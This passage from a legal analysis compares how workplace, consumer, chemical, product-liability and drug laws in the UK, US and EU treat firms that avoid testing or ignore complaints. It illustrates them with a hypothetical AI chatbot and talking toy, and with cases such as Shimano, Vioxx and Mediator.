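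That defence is narrower than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. According to HSE guidance for inspectors, a defendant need do no more when the sacrifice needed to avoid a risk is grossly disproportionate to it and the risk is insignificant by comparison. A negligence rule based on actual knowledge excused Halden from making the $20 million repair because it cost twice the expected harm. A cost of twice the risk might well not be grossly disproportionate, in which case Halden would have to make the repair on suspicion alone or run the test to find out whether it was needed. Ignorance would then be a much less useful strategy, although courts apply no fixed ratio, so the result would be uncertain.

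### What a firm should have learned from complaints

American consumer law requires firms to act on safety information they receive after selling a product. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must immediately tell the regulator when they obtain certain information about a product. This includes information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if nobody has been hurt.

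On its face this is a duty to report, so a firm could try to satisfy it by learning as little as possible. The Consumer Product Safety Commission largely closes this loophole with a rule on imputed knowledge, 16 CFR 1115.11. The rule treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by using due care to check whether complaints were true.

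The Commission also normally expects information to reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days. If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm can investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. After those ten days, the Commission treats the firm as having all the information a diligent investigation would have produced, whether or not anyone investigated. The firm must report within 24 hours of having reportable information, and the Commission urges firms to report if in doubt.

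Suppose this law covered Halden's chatbot, and several users emailed Halden to say that the chatbot had recommended a dangerous mixture of pills. Halden's two-week test would take ten working days. If due care required the test, the Commission could treat Halden as knowing the result on the eleventh day, even if Halden had deleted the emails. Under the California rule on AI incidents, by contrast, the deadline runs from "discovering" the incident.

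*The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026) describes a recent example involving Shimano, which makes bicycle parts. Between 2013 and 2022, Shimano received thousands of warranty claims for cranksets (the parts that connect the pedals to the chain) that came apart while people were riding. Dozens of people complained of serious injuries, including broken bones. Shimano made nine changes to the cranksets' design and manufacture, but according to the Commission it did not report the problem until it recalled 680,000 of them in September 2023. In March 2026 it agreed to pay an $11.5 million civil penalty.

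Almost everything in that history is on the Commission's list of information that a firm should study, which includes consumer complaints, requests for replacements, and safety-related design changes. The Commission also presumes that a fracture is a serious injury. A firm that used all the time allowed would still have to report about 16 working days after a complaint that raised the question. The thousands of warranty claims over nine years were enough to raise it, though a single early claim might not have been.

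Henry and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, explain that a "knowing" violation includes presumed knowledge, so a company can be penalised for something it should have discovered through reasonable diligence. Without this rule, a company could fall back on the defence that its warranty staff saw the claims and its engineers changed the design, but nobody connected the two. The penalty against Shimano did not depend on presumed knowledge, because the Commission's case was that the company already had the necessary information.

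The penalty came to about $17 for each recalled crankset. The law caps civil penalties at $17.15 million for a related series of violations, so further delay adds nothing to the penalty once it reaches the cap. If replacing each crankset cost, hypothetically, $100, the recall would cost $68 million, about four times the maximum penalty. A company that hoped never to need a recall might risk the penalty. Criminal penalties are harder to treat as a business expense. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison, and the case against the appliance maker Gree led to a $91 million criminal resolution and prison sentences for executives.

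The Commission also gives firms less reason to avoid reporting. A firm can report while denying that its product is defective, and the Commission does not routinely publish reports before its staff make a preliminary finding of a hazard. According to Henry and colleagues, many reports lead to no corrective action.

The Commission's case for imputing knowledge to a firm is weakest when the firm had no clues. Most of the Commission's examples start from information a firm has received or already has in its files, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or quality control data. They also include information about a product's use abroad that the firm reasonably should have obtained. But section 15(b) does not impose a general duty to test products before sale. If Tomas's doctors never ask where he got his advice and no user complains, the Commission would find it hard to say what Halden should have checked.

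### Chemicals with no data

The original American law on chemicals had this problem in a more extreme form. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make companies test their chemicals only by adopting a formal rule. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies produced it in large quantities and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it.

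The risk finding was circular because the EPA needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order the tests that would show whether it was. In 1988 a federal appeals court eased the requirement in Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA, holding that the agency needed only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk. Each testing rule still took years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

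A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production of a new chemical and hand over the safety data it had, but it did not have to produce any new data. The Act also required companies to report information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but a company that had run no tests had nothing to report. The Act did not treat companies as knowing the results of tests they had reasonably chosen not to run.

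In 1998 the EPA measured the effect in its *Chemical Hazard Data Availability Study*. It searched for public results from a basic set of tests on almost 3,000 chemicals that the United States produced or imported at more than a million pounds a year. The set included tests for short-term poisoning, birth defects, genetic damage and harm to wildlife. The EPA found no basic toxicity data for 43% of the chemicals and the full set for only 7%, or about 200.

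The study counted only public data, so some companies may have had results in their files, and it doesn't prove that companies were avoiding bad news. The EPA put the cost of the full set of tests at about $200,000 per chemical, and each manufacturer had a reason to wait for a competitor to pay. The law also gave them little reason to hurry. After the study appeared, the EPA started a voluntary programme and companies agreed to supply basic data on more than 2,000 chemicals, so most of them evidently could do the work or find the results when pressed.

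Congress changed the testing rules in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA can now order tests without a formal rule and without first finding a risk, if it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one. It must also reach a decision on every new chemical before production begins. Previously, a company could start production if the review period ended without agency action. If the EPA lacks enough information to judge a new chemical, it must restrict the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk.

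The reform let the EPA require tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, but the agency still has to initiate them. It must explain why it needs each test, and no standard set of results is compulsory for every chemical. An agency short of staff or political support can leave gaps in the safety data.

Under the European Union's REACH regulation of 2006, a firm that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency before selling it, even if nobody suspects it is harmful. Some substances, such as polymers, are exempt. The firm must supply data on the substance, and the requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Article 5 of the regulation is titled "No data, no market".

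An American chemical company could once keep selling a chemical while the EPA struggled to justify requiring a test. Under REACH, a company that lacks the data cannot lawfully sell, so a company that doesn't look loses the whole European market. REACH also requires companies registering the same substance to share animal test results and divide the cost, which gives each company less reason to wait for another to pay.

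A company can run every test on a fixed list and still miss a hazard that is not on it. It can also run the tests poorly. Before the agency gives a registration number, it checks that the file is complete, but REACH expressly excludes the quality of the data from that check. The agency later examines a share of the files more closely. The minimum share was 5% until 2020, when the EU raised it to 20%. A company could therefore submit poor data with a fair chance that nobody would examine it soon, just as Halden preferred the weak test whenever the regulator accepted either one.

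### The European risk analysis

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, makes manufacturers work out what could go wrong with their products, since it would be impractical to list tests for every consumer product, from candles to scooters. Article 9 requires a manufacturer to carry out an internal risk analysis and draw up technical documentation before selling a product. Where the possible risks justify it, the documentation must analyse those risks, explain how the manufacturer dealt with them, and include the results of any test reports. The manufacturer must keep it up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

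A manufacturer that did no risk analysis has broken the rule even if its product is safe, and an authority can establish this by asking for the file. Judging whether an analysis was adequate is harder, because the regulation lists matters to consider, such as the product's design, its effect on other products, and whether children are likely to use it, but does not set a number of tests or a pass mark. A product that follows the relevant European standards is presumed safe with respect to the risks those standards cover.

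After sale, manufacturers must still investigate complaints and accident reports. If they consider a product dangerous, or have reason to believe it is from the "information in their possession", they must act at once to make it safe, withdraw it or recall it, and must inform consumers and the authorities. The reason-to-believe test is narrower than the American rule on due care. A manufacturer that ignored complaints would more clearly breach the duty to investigate them than the duty to act on what they revealed. Each member state sets its own penalties.

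The regulation applies where EU law lacks a more specific safety rule on the same risk, much as section 6 does in Britain. It does not cover medicines, for example, because they have their own approval system.

### When has a firm looked enough?

The table compares what starts each duty and what satisfies it.

| Law | When a firm has to look | How much is enough | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
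| Section 6 of the 1974 Act | When designing or making a workplace article or substance | "Necessary" research, including reliable work by others | Which research was missing and why it was necessary |
| Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act | No separate duty to research | Whatever leaves nothing more that is reasonably practicable | A material risk to people |
| US section 15(b) | When complaints or other information suggest a hazard | A diligent investigation, normally within ten working days | What the firm knew, or would have learned with due care |
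| US chemicals law since 2016 | When the EPA requires a test | The tests the EPA specifies | Why it needs the data, then that the firm did not comply |
| REACH | Before making or importing a tonne or more a year | A list of data that grows with tonnage | That the firm sold without registering, or that its data fall short |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Before sale, and again after complaints | An analysis suited to the product's risks | A missing or inadequate analysis |

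A list of required tests is the easiest standard to enforce, because an official can see that a result is missing without knowing what the test would have found. A list works best when the main hazards are familiar, since whoever writes it has to know what to test for. A broader standard such as "necessary research" can cover hazards that no official anticipated, but to enforce it, an official has to persuade a court that the manufacturer should have anticipated them.

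If the law required only a list of tests written for short conversations, Halden could comply without finding the fault. Under a duty to analyse risks, an inspector could ask why Halden had considered only short conversations when its own records showed that many users talked to the chatbot for hours. A regulator could combine the approaches by requiring a short list of tests and a written explanation of what else might go wrong.

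Of these laws, only the chemical rules clearly exclude software. Section 6 covers an "article for use at work", which includes plant. The Act defines plant broadly, as any machinery, equipment or appliance, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Software that steers a factory robot is easily seen as part of the machine, but a chatbot that an office rents over the internet fits the definition less naturally. HSE says its role includes regulating AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, equipment and products, but this does not settle whether an AI model on its own is an article.

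Sections 2 and 3 apply to how an employer runs its business, so it would not matter whether an AI scheduler was an "article". If a warehouse let the scheduler set a pace of work that injured people's backs, a prosecutor would have to show the risk to the workers. The defendant would be the warehouse, though, and perhaps not the company that built the software.

American law defines a consumer product as an article or a component of one. That includes a smartwatch, and Fitbit paid a $12.5 million civil penalty in one of the Commission's recent cases, but it is unclear whether the definition covers an app or chatbot sold by itself. The European regulation covers "any item" intended for consumers or likely to reach them. Its definition does not mention software, but its list of matters to assess includes cybersecurity features and a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities".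 The preamble to the EU AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk under the Act.

The regulation therefore clearly applies to a talking toy, whether or not it applies to a chatbot alone. A toy maker that put Halden's model inside a teddy bear would have to analyse the risks of what the bear might tell a child. To do this properly, the toy maker would need evidence about the model, and it would depend on Halden for most of that evidence, as South Wales Police depended on NEC.

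## How does injury liability treat a manufacturer that never tested?

A regulator can fine a manufacturer for failing to run a test without knowing what the test would have shown, but an injured person who sues usually has to prove that the missing test made a difference. American courts make this easier by assuming that a manufacturer knows what an expert would know, but some refuse to award damages for the failure to test alone. The European Union's new product liability law avoids part of the problem because liability depends on whether the product was defective, not on whether the manufacturer was careless.

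### The knowledge of an expert

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a workday he blew asbestos dust out of his nose by the handful, and his workmates believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis, a lung disease, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. No manufacturer had ever warned him. Judge Wisdom (1973) explained in *Clarence Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* why a federal appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against six manufacturers.

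The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers before about 1968. Wisdom answered that the law holds a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", so it must at least keep up with the science. It must also test its product, doing more research when the danger is greater, and cannot rely on others to warn of dangers. None of these manufacturers had tested how its products affected the workers who used them, or measured whether those workers were breathing more dust than the limit an association of industrial hygienists had recommended since 1947. The jury could therefore find that the danger was foreseeable.

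The duty to test dates back at least to MacPherson v. Buick (1916), in which New York's highest court held a car maker liable for a wheel it had bought from a reputable supplier. According to the summary in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the company had to put the car's parts through "ordinary and simple tests" before selling it.

The verdict against the asbestos manufacturers was for failing to warn. The duty to test mattered because it helped establish what they should have known. Other people had already done much of the research. An expert witness said that dozens of articles on asbestos and health had appeared before 1935. A 1945 study of Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis, but 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes longer than that to appear. In 1965 researchers examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers'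 union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. From this research, the court could tell what the manufacturers would have found if they had studied their customers' workers. It is much harder to know what a missing test would have shown when nobody has run a similar one.

### Why a missing test is not a claim of its own

Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975, and doctors diagnosed her with lupus, an autoimmune disease, about a year later. She and her husband sued Baxter Healthcare and the company that had made the implants. One jury cleared Baxter of strict liability and fraud, and a second found that it had not been negligent in designing or making the implants. Nine of the second jury's twelve members thought Baxter had been negligent in testing or inspecting them, but only eight thought this negligence had harmed her, one short of the nine she needed. The trial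 judge then ruled for Baxter on that claim.

The appeal judges agreed in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (Reardon, 1999), adopting the reasoning of a federal court in Minnesota in *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989). A manufacturer tests a product to discover its dangers, and then it must change the product or warn people. If it has designed and made the product safely and given adequate warnings, the lack of a test cannot by itself injure anyone.

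Valentine's side argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers nobody else knew about, because some dangers can be discovered only over time. Reardon replied that the company's liability would then depend on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done", which no California doctrine allowed. If one did, almost any injured person could point to a study the manufacturer never ran and ask a jury to imagine the results.

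The Minnesota court's reasoning is sound for a safe product. For a dangerous one, it relies on failure-to-warn law to hold liable a manufacturer that failed to test, and that law has a gap. In California, strict liability for failing to warn covers risks that were known or knowable given the best scientific knowledge of the time. *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Panelli, 1991) let an asbestos manufacturer defend itself with evidence that a risk was neither known nor knowable. If only the manufacturer is in a position to study a product, a danger may be unknowable simply because the manufacturer never tested for it.

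Valentine was a poor case for exposing this gap. Researchers had been publishing work on silicone in the body since 1948, and doctors had used the implants for ten years before Valentine received hers. By the second trial, more than 30 controlled studies had found no statistically significant risk of such diseases, so the missing tests would probably have found nothing either.

An unreleased AI model has no such outside literature, since often only the developer can examine it. Tomas, who went to hospital after following advice from Halden's chatbot, could still argue that the chatbot's fault was knowable, because Halden could have found it in two weeks with existing methods. His argument would be much weaker for a harm that only a three-year study of users could reveal.

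The outcome of a missing test is also easier to discover with software. If Halden has kept the version of the model that Tomas used, an expert can run the missing test on it today, whereas nobody can go back to 1965 and start a ten-year study of implants. Tomas would then have to show only what Halden would have done with the result. Some scholars would go further and put the burden of this uncertainty on the company that failed to test.

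### The drug that Gilead set aside

Gilead Sciences did run an early test of a drug that might have been safer than the one it was selling, but then stopped developing the new drug. Orrick, a law firm that represented Gilead, said in its announcement *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026) that roughly 23,000 people sued the company in California over the delay.

The plaintiffs had taken TDF, an HIV drug that Gilead began selling in 2001, and said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. Gilead was also studying a related drug, TAF. In a two-week trial, it gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10. The plaintiffs allege that the trial confirmed that TAF worked as well as TDF with less risk of these injuries, but that Gilead dropped TAF in 2004 to protect its sales of TDF. Gilead resumed work on TAF in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on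 TDF expired. Gilead denies knowing that TAF was safer, and says a clearly better drug would have brought in an extra $1 billion.

The plaintiffs claimed that Gilead had been negligent in delaying the alternative, not that TDF was defective. In January 2024 an appeal court let that claim proceed, but on 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court reversed and ordered judgment for Gilead. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, wrote for the majority that a drug company owes the users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to sell an allegedly safer one. One of the seven judges dissented.

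The majority faced a version of the problem in Valentine, because TAF had not been through large trials when Gilead set it aside. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval, and doctors might have kept prescribing TDF to some patients even if TAF had been approved. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million.

Groban also worried that liability would discourage research. If a promising early result could lead to a lawsuit, companies "might forgo early-stage research of backup candidates altogether". Firms similarly benefit from ignorance under the actual-knowledge rule in Shavell's model. The court took its prediction about research largely from Gilead and from organisations that filed briefs in the case, including a drug industry association. The dissenting judge, Evans, pointed out that courts in other states had applied negligence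 law to drug companies, and that Gilead had no evidence that useful work had stopped there.

In dissent, Evans would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew, and also argued that Gilead's patents gave it exclusive control over both drugs, so no competitor could have released TAF sooner. This objection is serious because, although the ruling removes one reason to avoid early research, it also lets a company delay a safer drug without being negligent. A duty based on what a reasonable company would have studied would reward ignorance less, but the majority did not trust juries to judge research priorities in hindsight.

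Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* stresses that the court's reasoning depends heavily on TAF's unfinished testing. A company that completed large trials and then shelved the safer drug might therefore be easier to sue, though Evans read the ruling as probably protecting that company too. The court did not disturb other claims, including defective design, inadequate warnings and fraud, or decide whether the same rule applies outside the drug industry.

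If Halden had a safer chatbot in development, Tomas would therefore do better to argue that the released one was defective. He could use the unreleased version as evidence that a safer design was possible.

### Wilful blindness requires a suspicion

Some laws apply only to a defendant who knew a particular fact, and wilful blindness can count as knowing it. In the leading American case, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not mention that it had copied SEB's, and the lawyer failed to find SEB's patent.

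In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had to know about the patent to be liable for encouraging others to infringe it, and that a jury could treat its behaviour as knowledge. For its behaviour to count as knowledge, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning of it (ruling text, FindLaw). The court rejected a lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the court had not previously applied this criminal law doctrine to a civil patent case, and that the new standard might extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

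Both requirements protect a company that never tested. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of the medicine fault was enough to make Halden negligent for skipping the test, but 10% is not a high probability. Simply failing to arrange a test may not count as a deliberate action either.

Suppose instead that several users complain about dangerous advice, and an engineer warns that the model is probably giving it to many others. A manager then cancels the test and tells staff to stop reading complaints. This is much closer to what Pentalpha did. Wilful blindness can apply to a company that starts to learn of a danger and then stops looking, but a company that never collected complaints may not have enough suspicion to be wilfully blind. The American consumer safety rule on imputed knowledge is broader because it applies whatever the company believed.

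### The new European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, the strict liability law described earlier, will apply from 9 December 2026. Covington (2025), a law firm, expects it to lead to more claims, partly because people can recover damages for psychological harm.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many have been slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which covers developments up to July 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve others, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared draft laws, and the remaining twelve of the 27 had not. CMS's *Transposition Time* says that Northern Ireland, although outside the EU, must implement the directive by the same deadline as the member states.

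If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, people injured there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as possible.

### An untested bear

Suppose a toy maker puts Halden's model into a talking bear and starts selling it in January 2027 in a country that has adopted the directive. Nobody has tested the bear in a conversation longer than five minutes. After an hour of pretend cooking, it tells a six-year-old called Mia that the red berries in her garden are good to eat. She eats them and spends a week in hospital. Her family can sue the toy maker, and also Halden as the maker of a defective component.

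The companies might argue that bad advice is not a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. Mia's family would answer that the bear's software generated the words, and that the directive counts software as a product. The rules are too recent for courts to have settled this point.

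If the claim survives that argument, the family can ask the court to order the toy maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. They need only present enough facts to make the claim "plausible", according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Mia's hospital records and a recording of the conversation might be enough.

If the toy maker withholds test results, the court must presume a defect. But if it never ran a test, it has no results to withhold, and the directive does not treat having no record as refusing to disclose one. At this stage, a company that never tested is better off than one that tested and found the fault, whether it hid or disclosed the result.

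The missing records help Mia's family more when they try to prove the defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. EU law requires a risk analysis before sale, so if the toy maker cannot produce one, the family can argue that the bear failed to meet such a requirement. The toy maker would reply that the missing document is the company's failure and doesn't show that the bear itself failed to meet a requirement. The directive's preamble gives a clearer example of a product that fails one, which is a product without a legally required logging function. The family's argument would be stronger if the law required a specific test rather than a general analysis.

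The family could also have an expert run the missing test by buying another bear and repeating the hour of pretend cooking. In the 2015 Boston Scientific case, the Court of Justice held that heart devices from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a patient's own device was faulty, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. Two copies of the same software have even more in common than two pacemakers, so a fault in one bear is good evidence of the same fault in the others, unless the toy maker has since updated the software.

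If it has, and nobody kept the old version, the lack of records again helps the family. They can argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult and ask the court to presume it, if they can show that a defect was likely. A company with thorough test records could answer that the family should use those records to prove the defect, but this toy maker has none.

Because liability is strict, the family does not have to prove what a test would have changed, only that the defect caused the injury.

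The toy maker could rebut a presumption of defect with records of thousands of long conversations that contained no dangerous answer. A company that never tested would have to start testing during the lawsuit, and might find the defect.

The toy maker's only remaining defence would be the development risk defence, which applies if no one could have discovered the defect while the bear was under the toy maker's control. That period can continue for as long as the toy maker supplies software updates. Anyone could have discovered the defect by talking to the bear for an hour, so the defence would probably fail.

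Some countries exclude this defence for some or all products. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission. They can also introduce new ones for particular types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A company could therefore avoid liability in one country but not in another on the same evidence.

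### The proposal the EU withdrew

The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover a job applicant rejected by a biased AI tool, or a business that lost money because of an AI system's mistake. They must bring a different kind of claim, often under national laws that require proof of fault.

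In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did or failed to do. If a company had skipped a test that the law required to prevent a particular harm, this presumption might have spared the victim from proving how the omission affected the system's output.

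The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The withdrawal took effect later that year. The Commission said it would consider whether to make a new proposal or take a different approach. Until it does either, someone with a fault-based claim over a missing AI test has to rely on each country's rules about evidence and causation.

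## How does drug law make companies search for harm?

Drug law relies much less on lawsuits. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States or the European Union until it has persuaded a regulator that the medicine works and is safe enough to use. After that, it must keep collecting and analyzing evidence of harm for as long as the medicine is on sale. Regulators call this pharmacovigilance.

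### Proof before sale

American law has required evidence that new drugs are safe since 1938 and that they are effective since 1962. A company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves its application, and the FDA must refuse an application that lacks "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. The FDA does not have to suspect a particular danger first, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency once did before it could order tests on a chemical.

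Drug law goes further than the European rule of "no data, no market" for chemicals. A chemical company can register a substance without the agency finding it safe, but a drug company needs the regulator's approval. The drug company usually starts with laboratory and animal tests, moves on to small groups of volunteers, and finishes with trials on hundreds or thousands of patients. In the final trials, researchers usually assign patients at random to get either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment.

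Even good trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a new migraine pill causes liver failure in one user in 5,000, and 3,000 people take it in the trials. The chance that none of them develops liver failure is about 55%. The company would need about 15,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

### One side effect, step by step

After approval, 500,000 people take the pill in a year and 100 of them have liver failure. Most of their doctors never connect it with a migraine pill, or do not get round to reporting it, but six send a report to the company or the regulator. A company that receives a report of a serious suspected reaction generally has 15 days to pass it on, and it must do so even if it doubts that the drug was to blame. (The American deadline covers only serious reactions that the drug's label does not already list.)

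Six reports are easy to overlook in a database of a million, so regulators and companies use statistics to find them. One common measure divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction by the share for all other drugs. If 6 of the 600 reports about the pill mention liver failure, its share is 1%. If 2,000 of the million reports about other drugs mention it, their share is 0.2%, and the ratio is 5. A rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal, or a suspicion worth investigating, provided there are at least three reports and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

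The ratio does not measure how dangerous the pill is, because the database does not record how many people took it, and a newspaper story about one patient could prompt many more doctors to report. Someone therefore has to read the six reports and check whether the illness began after the first dose, whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the pill, and whether the patient drank heavily.

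The company must also discuss the suspicion in its next periodic safety report, where it weighs everything it has learned about the drug's harms against the drug's benefits. The standard European timetable requires a report every six months for the first two years on sale, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, although regulators can set other dates.

If the question is still open, the regulator can order a study. Researchers might use health insurance records to compare 200,000 people who took the pill with 200,000 similar people who took an older one. If 40 people in the first group and 4 in the second had liver failure, the pill is the likely cause. The regulator could then require a warning and regular blood tests, limit the pill to patients whom nothing else helps, or take it off the market. No patient has to sue or prove what caused their own illness.

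### Who has to look

For as long as the company holds the approval, European law requires it to scientifically evaluate all the safety information it has, consider how to reduce the risks and act where necessary. The company must also keep a "qualified person" for pharmacovigilance permanently available. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for the whole system, which makes it harder for the company to say that its complaints staff and its scientists never spoke to each other.

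The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaches these duties for a medicine approved for the whole EU. The fine can be up to 5% of the company's EU turnover in the previous year, and the Commission can add daily penalties until the company complies. The Commission does not have to prove that any patient suffered harm.

In the United States, the FDA once had little power to order a safety study of a drug already on sale, so it mostly relied on companies' promises. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that when Congress changed the law in 2007, the agency's records classed 63% of unfinished studies as not yet started, though consultants had not yet checked those records. The FDA can now require a study to assess a known serious risk, investigate a signal of serious risk, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the data suggest.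 It must first find that side effect reports and its own monitoring of health records would not be enough.

According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, a company that misses the original timetable for one of these safety studies breaks the law unless it shows good cause. But the 2007 law capped the civil penalties at $10 million for all violations in one proceeding, before later adjustments for inflation. Under the EU rules, by contrast, a company with European sales of €10 billion could face a fine of €500 million.

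Accelerated approval relies more on later studies. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious illness on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm that patients do better. A company already selling the drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require the confirming trial to be under way before approval, made companies report progress about every six months, and sped up the procedure for withdrawing approval.

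The old procedure could be very slow. A trial published in 2019 found that Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, did not work. The FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

### The reports Roche did not evaluate

In 2012 British inspectors visited the drug company Roche at Welwyn and learned of some 80,000 reports about its medicines that nobody had evaluated as possible side effects. The reports came from a support programme for American patients. European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine* puts the number that included deaths at 15,161. Many of Roche's medicines treat cancer, so these patients may have died of the disease rather than the drugs.

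At the Commission's request, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened an infringement procedure against Roche in October 2012, the first under the fining rules, covering 19 medicines. According to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the agency finished its report in April 2014, the Commission sent the file back for more work in July 2015, and the agency delivered an updated report in July 2016. Roche meanwhile went to the High Court in London to challenge how the British regulator had carried out its repeat inspections, and lost.

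The Commission closed the case on 15 December 2017 without imposing a fine, according to PharmTech's *Infringement Procedure Against Roche Closed by EU* (2017). Roche had accepted all the inspectors' findings and fixed the problems to the Commission's satisfaction. FDAnews' *EMA Finishes Second Inquiry on Roche's Pharmacovigilance* reported that the agency's second inquiry found no new safety concerns. The authorities never established that the neglected reports had led to harm.

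That does not excuse Roche, which could not have known the reports were harmless until someone read them. But the procedure took more than five years, and a company that expects the same treatment might wait for an inspection before doing the work it should have done anyway. It would then have to pay for that work and for lawyers, and would get some bad publicity.

### Vioxx and the trial nobody could order

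In 1999, Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. To test this, it gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The results, published in November 2000, showed about half as many serious stomach problems with Vioxx but more heart attacks. Each group had about 4,000 patients, and there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, but the published article included only 17 of the 20.

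Either Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. A trial against a placebo could have shown which was true, but the FDA had no power to order one for a drug already on sale. It could ask for a trial, negotiate over the label or try to withdraw the drug. The label included the heart findings from April 2002. Merck never completed a trial designed mainly to measure the danger to the heart. It planned instead to gather heart data from long placebo trials it was running for other purposes.

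One of those trials tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. By September 2004, 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after more than 80 million people had taken it.

About 27,000 lawsuits followed. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the others. The lawsuits also forced Merck to hand over internal documents. In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had worked as experts for the plaintiffs, described a company analysis from April 2001 of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. In that analysis, 34 of 1,069 patients on Vioxx had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo.

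According to Psaty and Kronmal, Merck did not promptly give that analysis to the FDA, and instead supplied one that left out deaths well after patients had stopped taking the drug, which made the gap look smaller. Merck denied hiding anything. The litigation produced compensation and a much better record of what the company had known, but only after the drug was off the market. The FDA's 2007 power to order studies was partly a response to Vioxx.

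### Mediator in the French courts

The French company Servier sold Mediator from 1976 to 2009 as a treatment for people with diabetes, and some doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The body converts Mediator into norfenfluramine. It also makes norfenfluramine from two appetite suppressants that Servier withdrew in 1997 because of damage to heart valves. Estimates of the deaths from Mediator range from 500 to 2,000.

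Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024) translates extracts from the Paris appeal court's judgment. In 1993 a study showed that Mediator and one of the appetite suppressants produced the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood. Servier did not volunteer this result to the regulator, even when it applied to renew Mediator's approval in 1997. There had been reports since 1989 of dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs of patients who took Mediator with other drugs, and in June 1999 a Paris hospital reported a case in a patient who had taken only Mediator.

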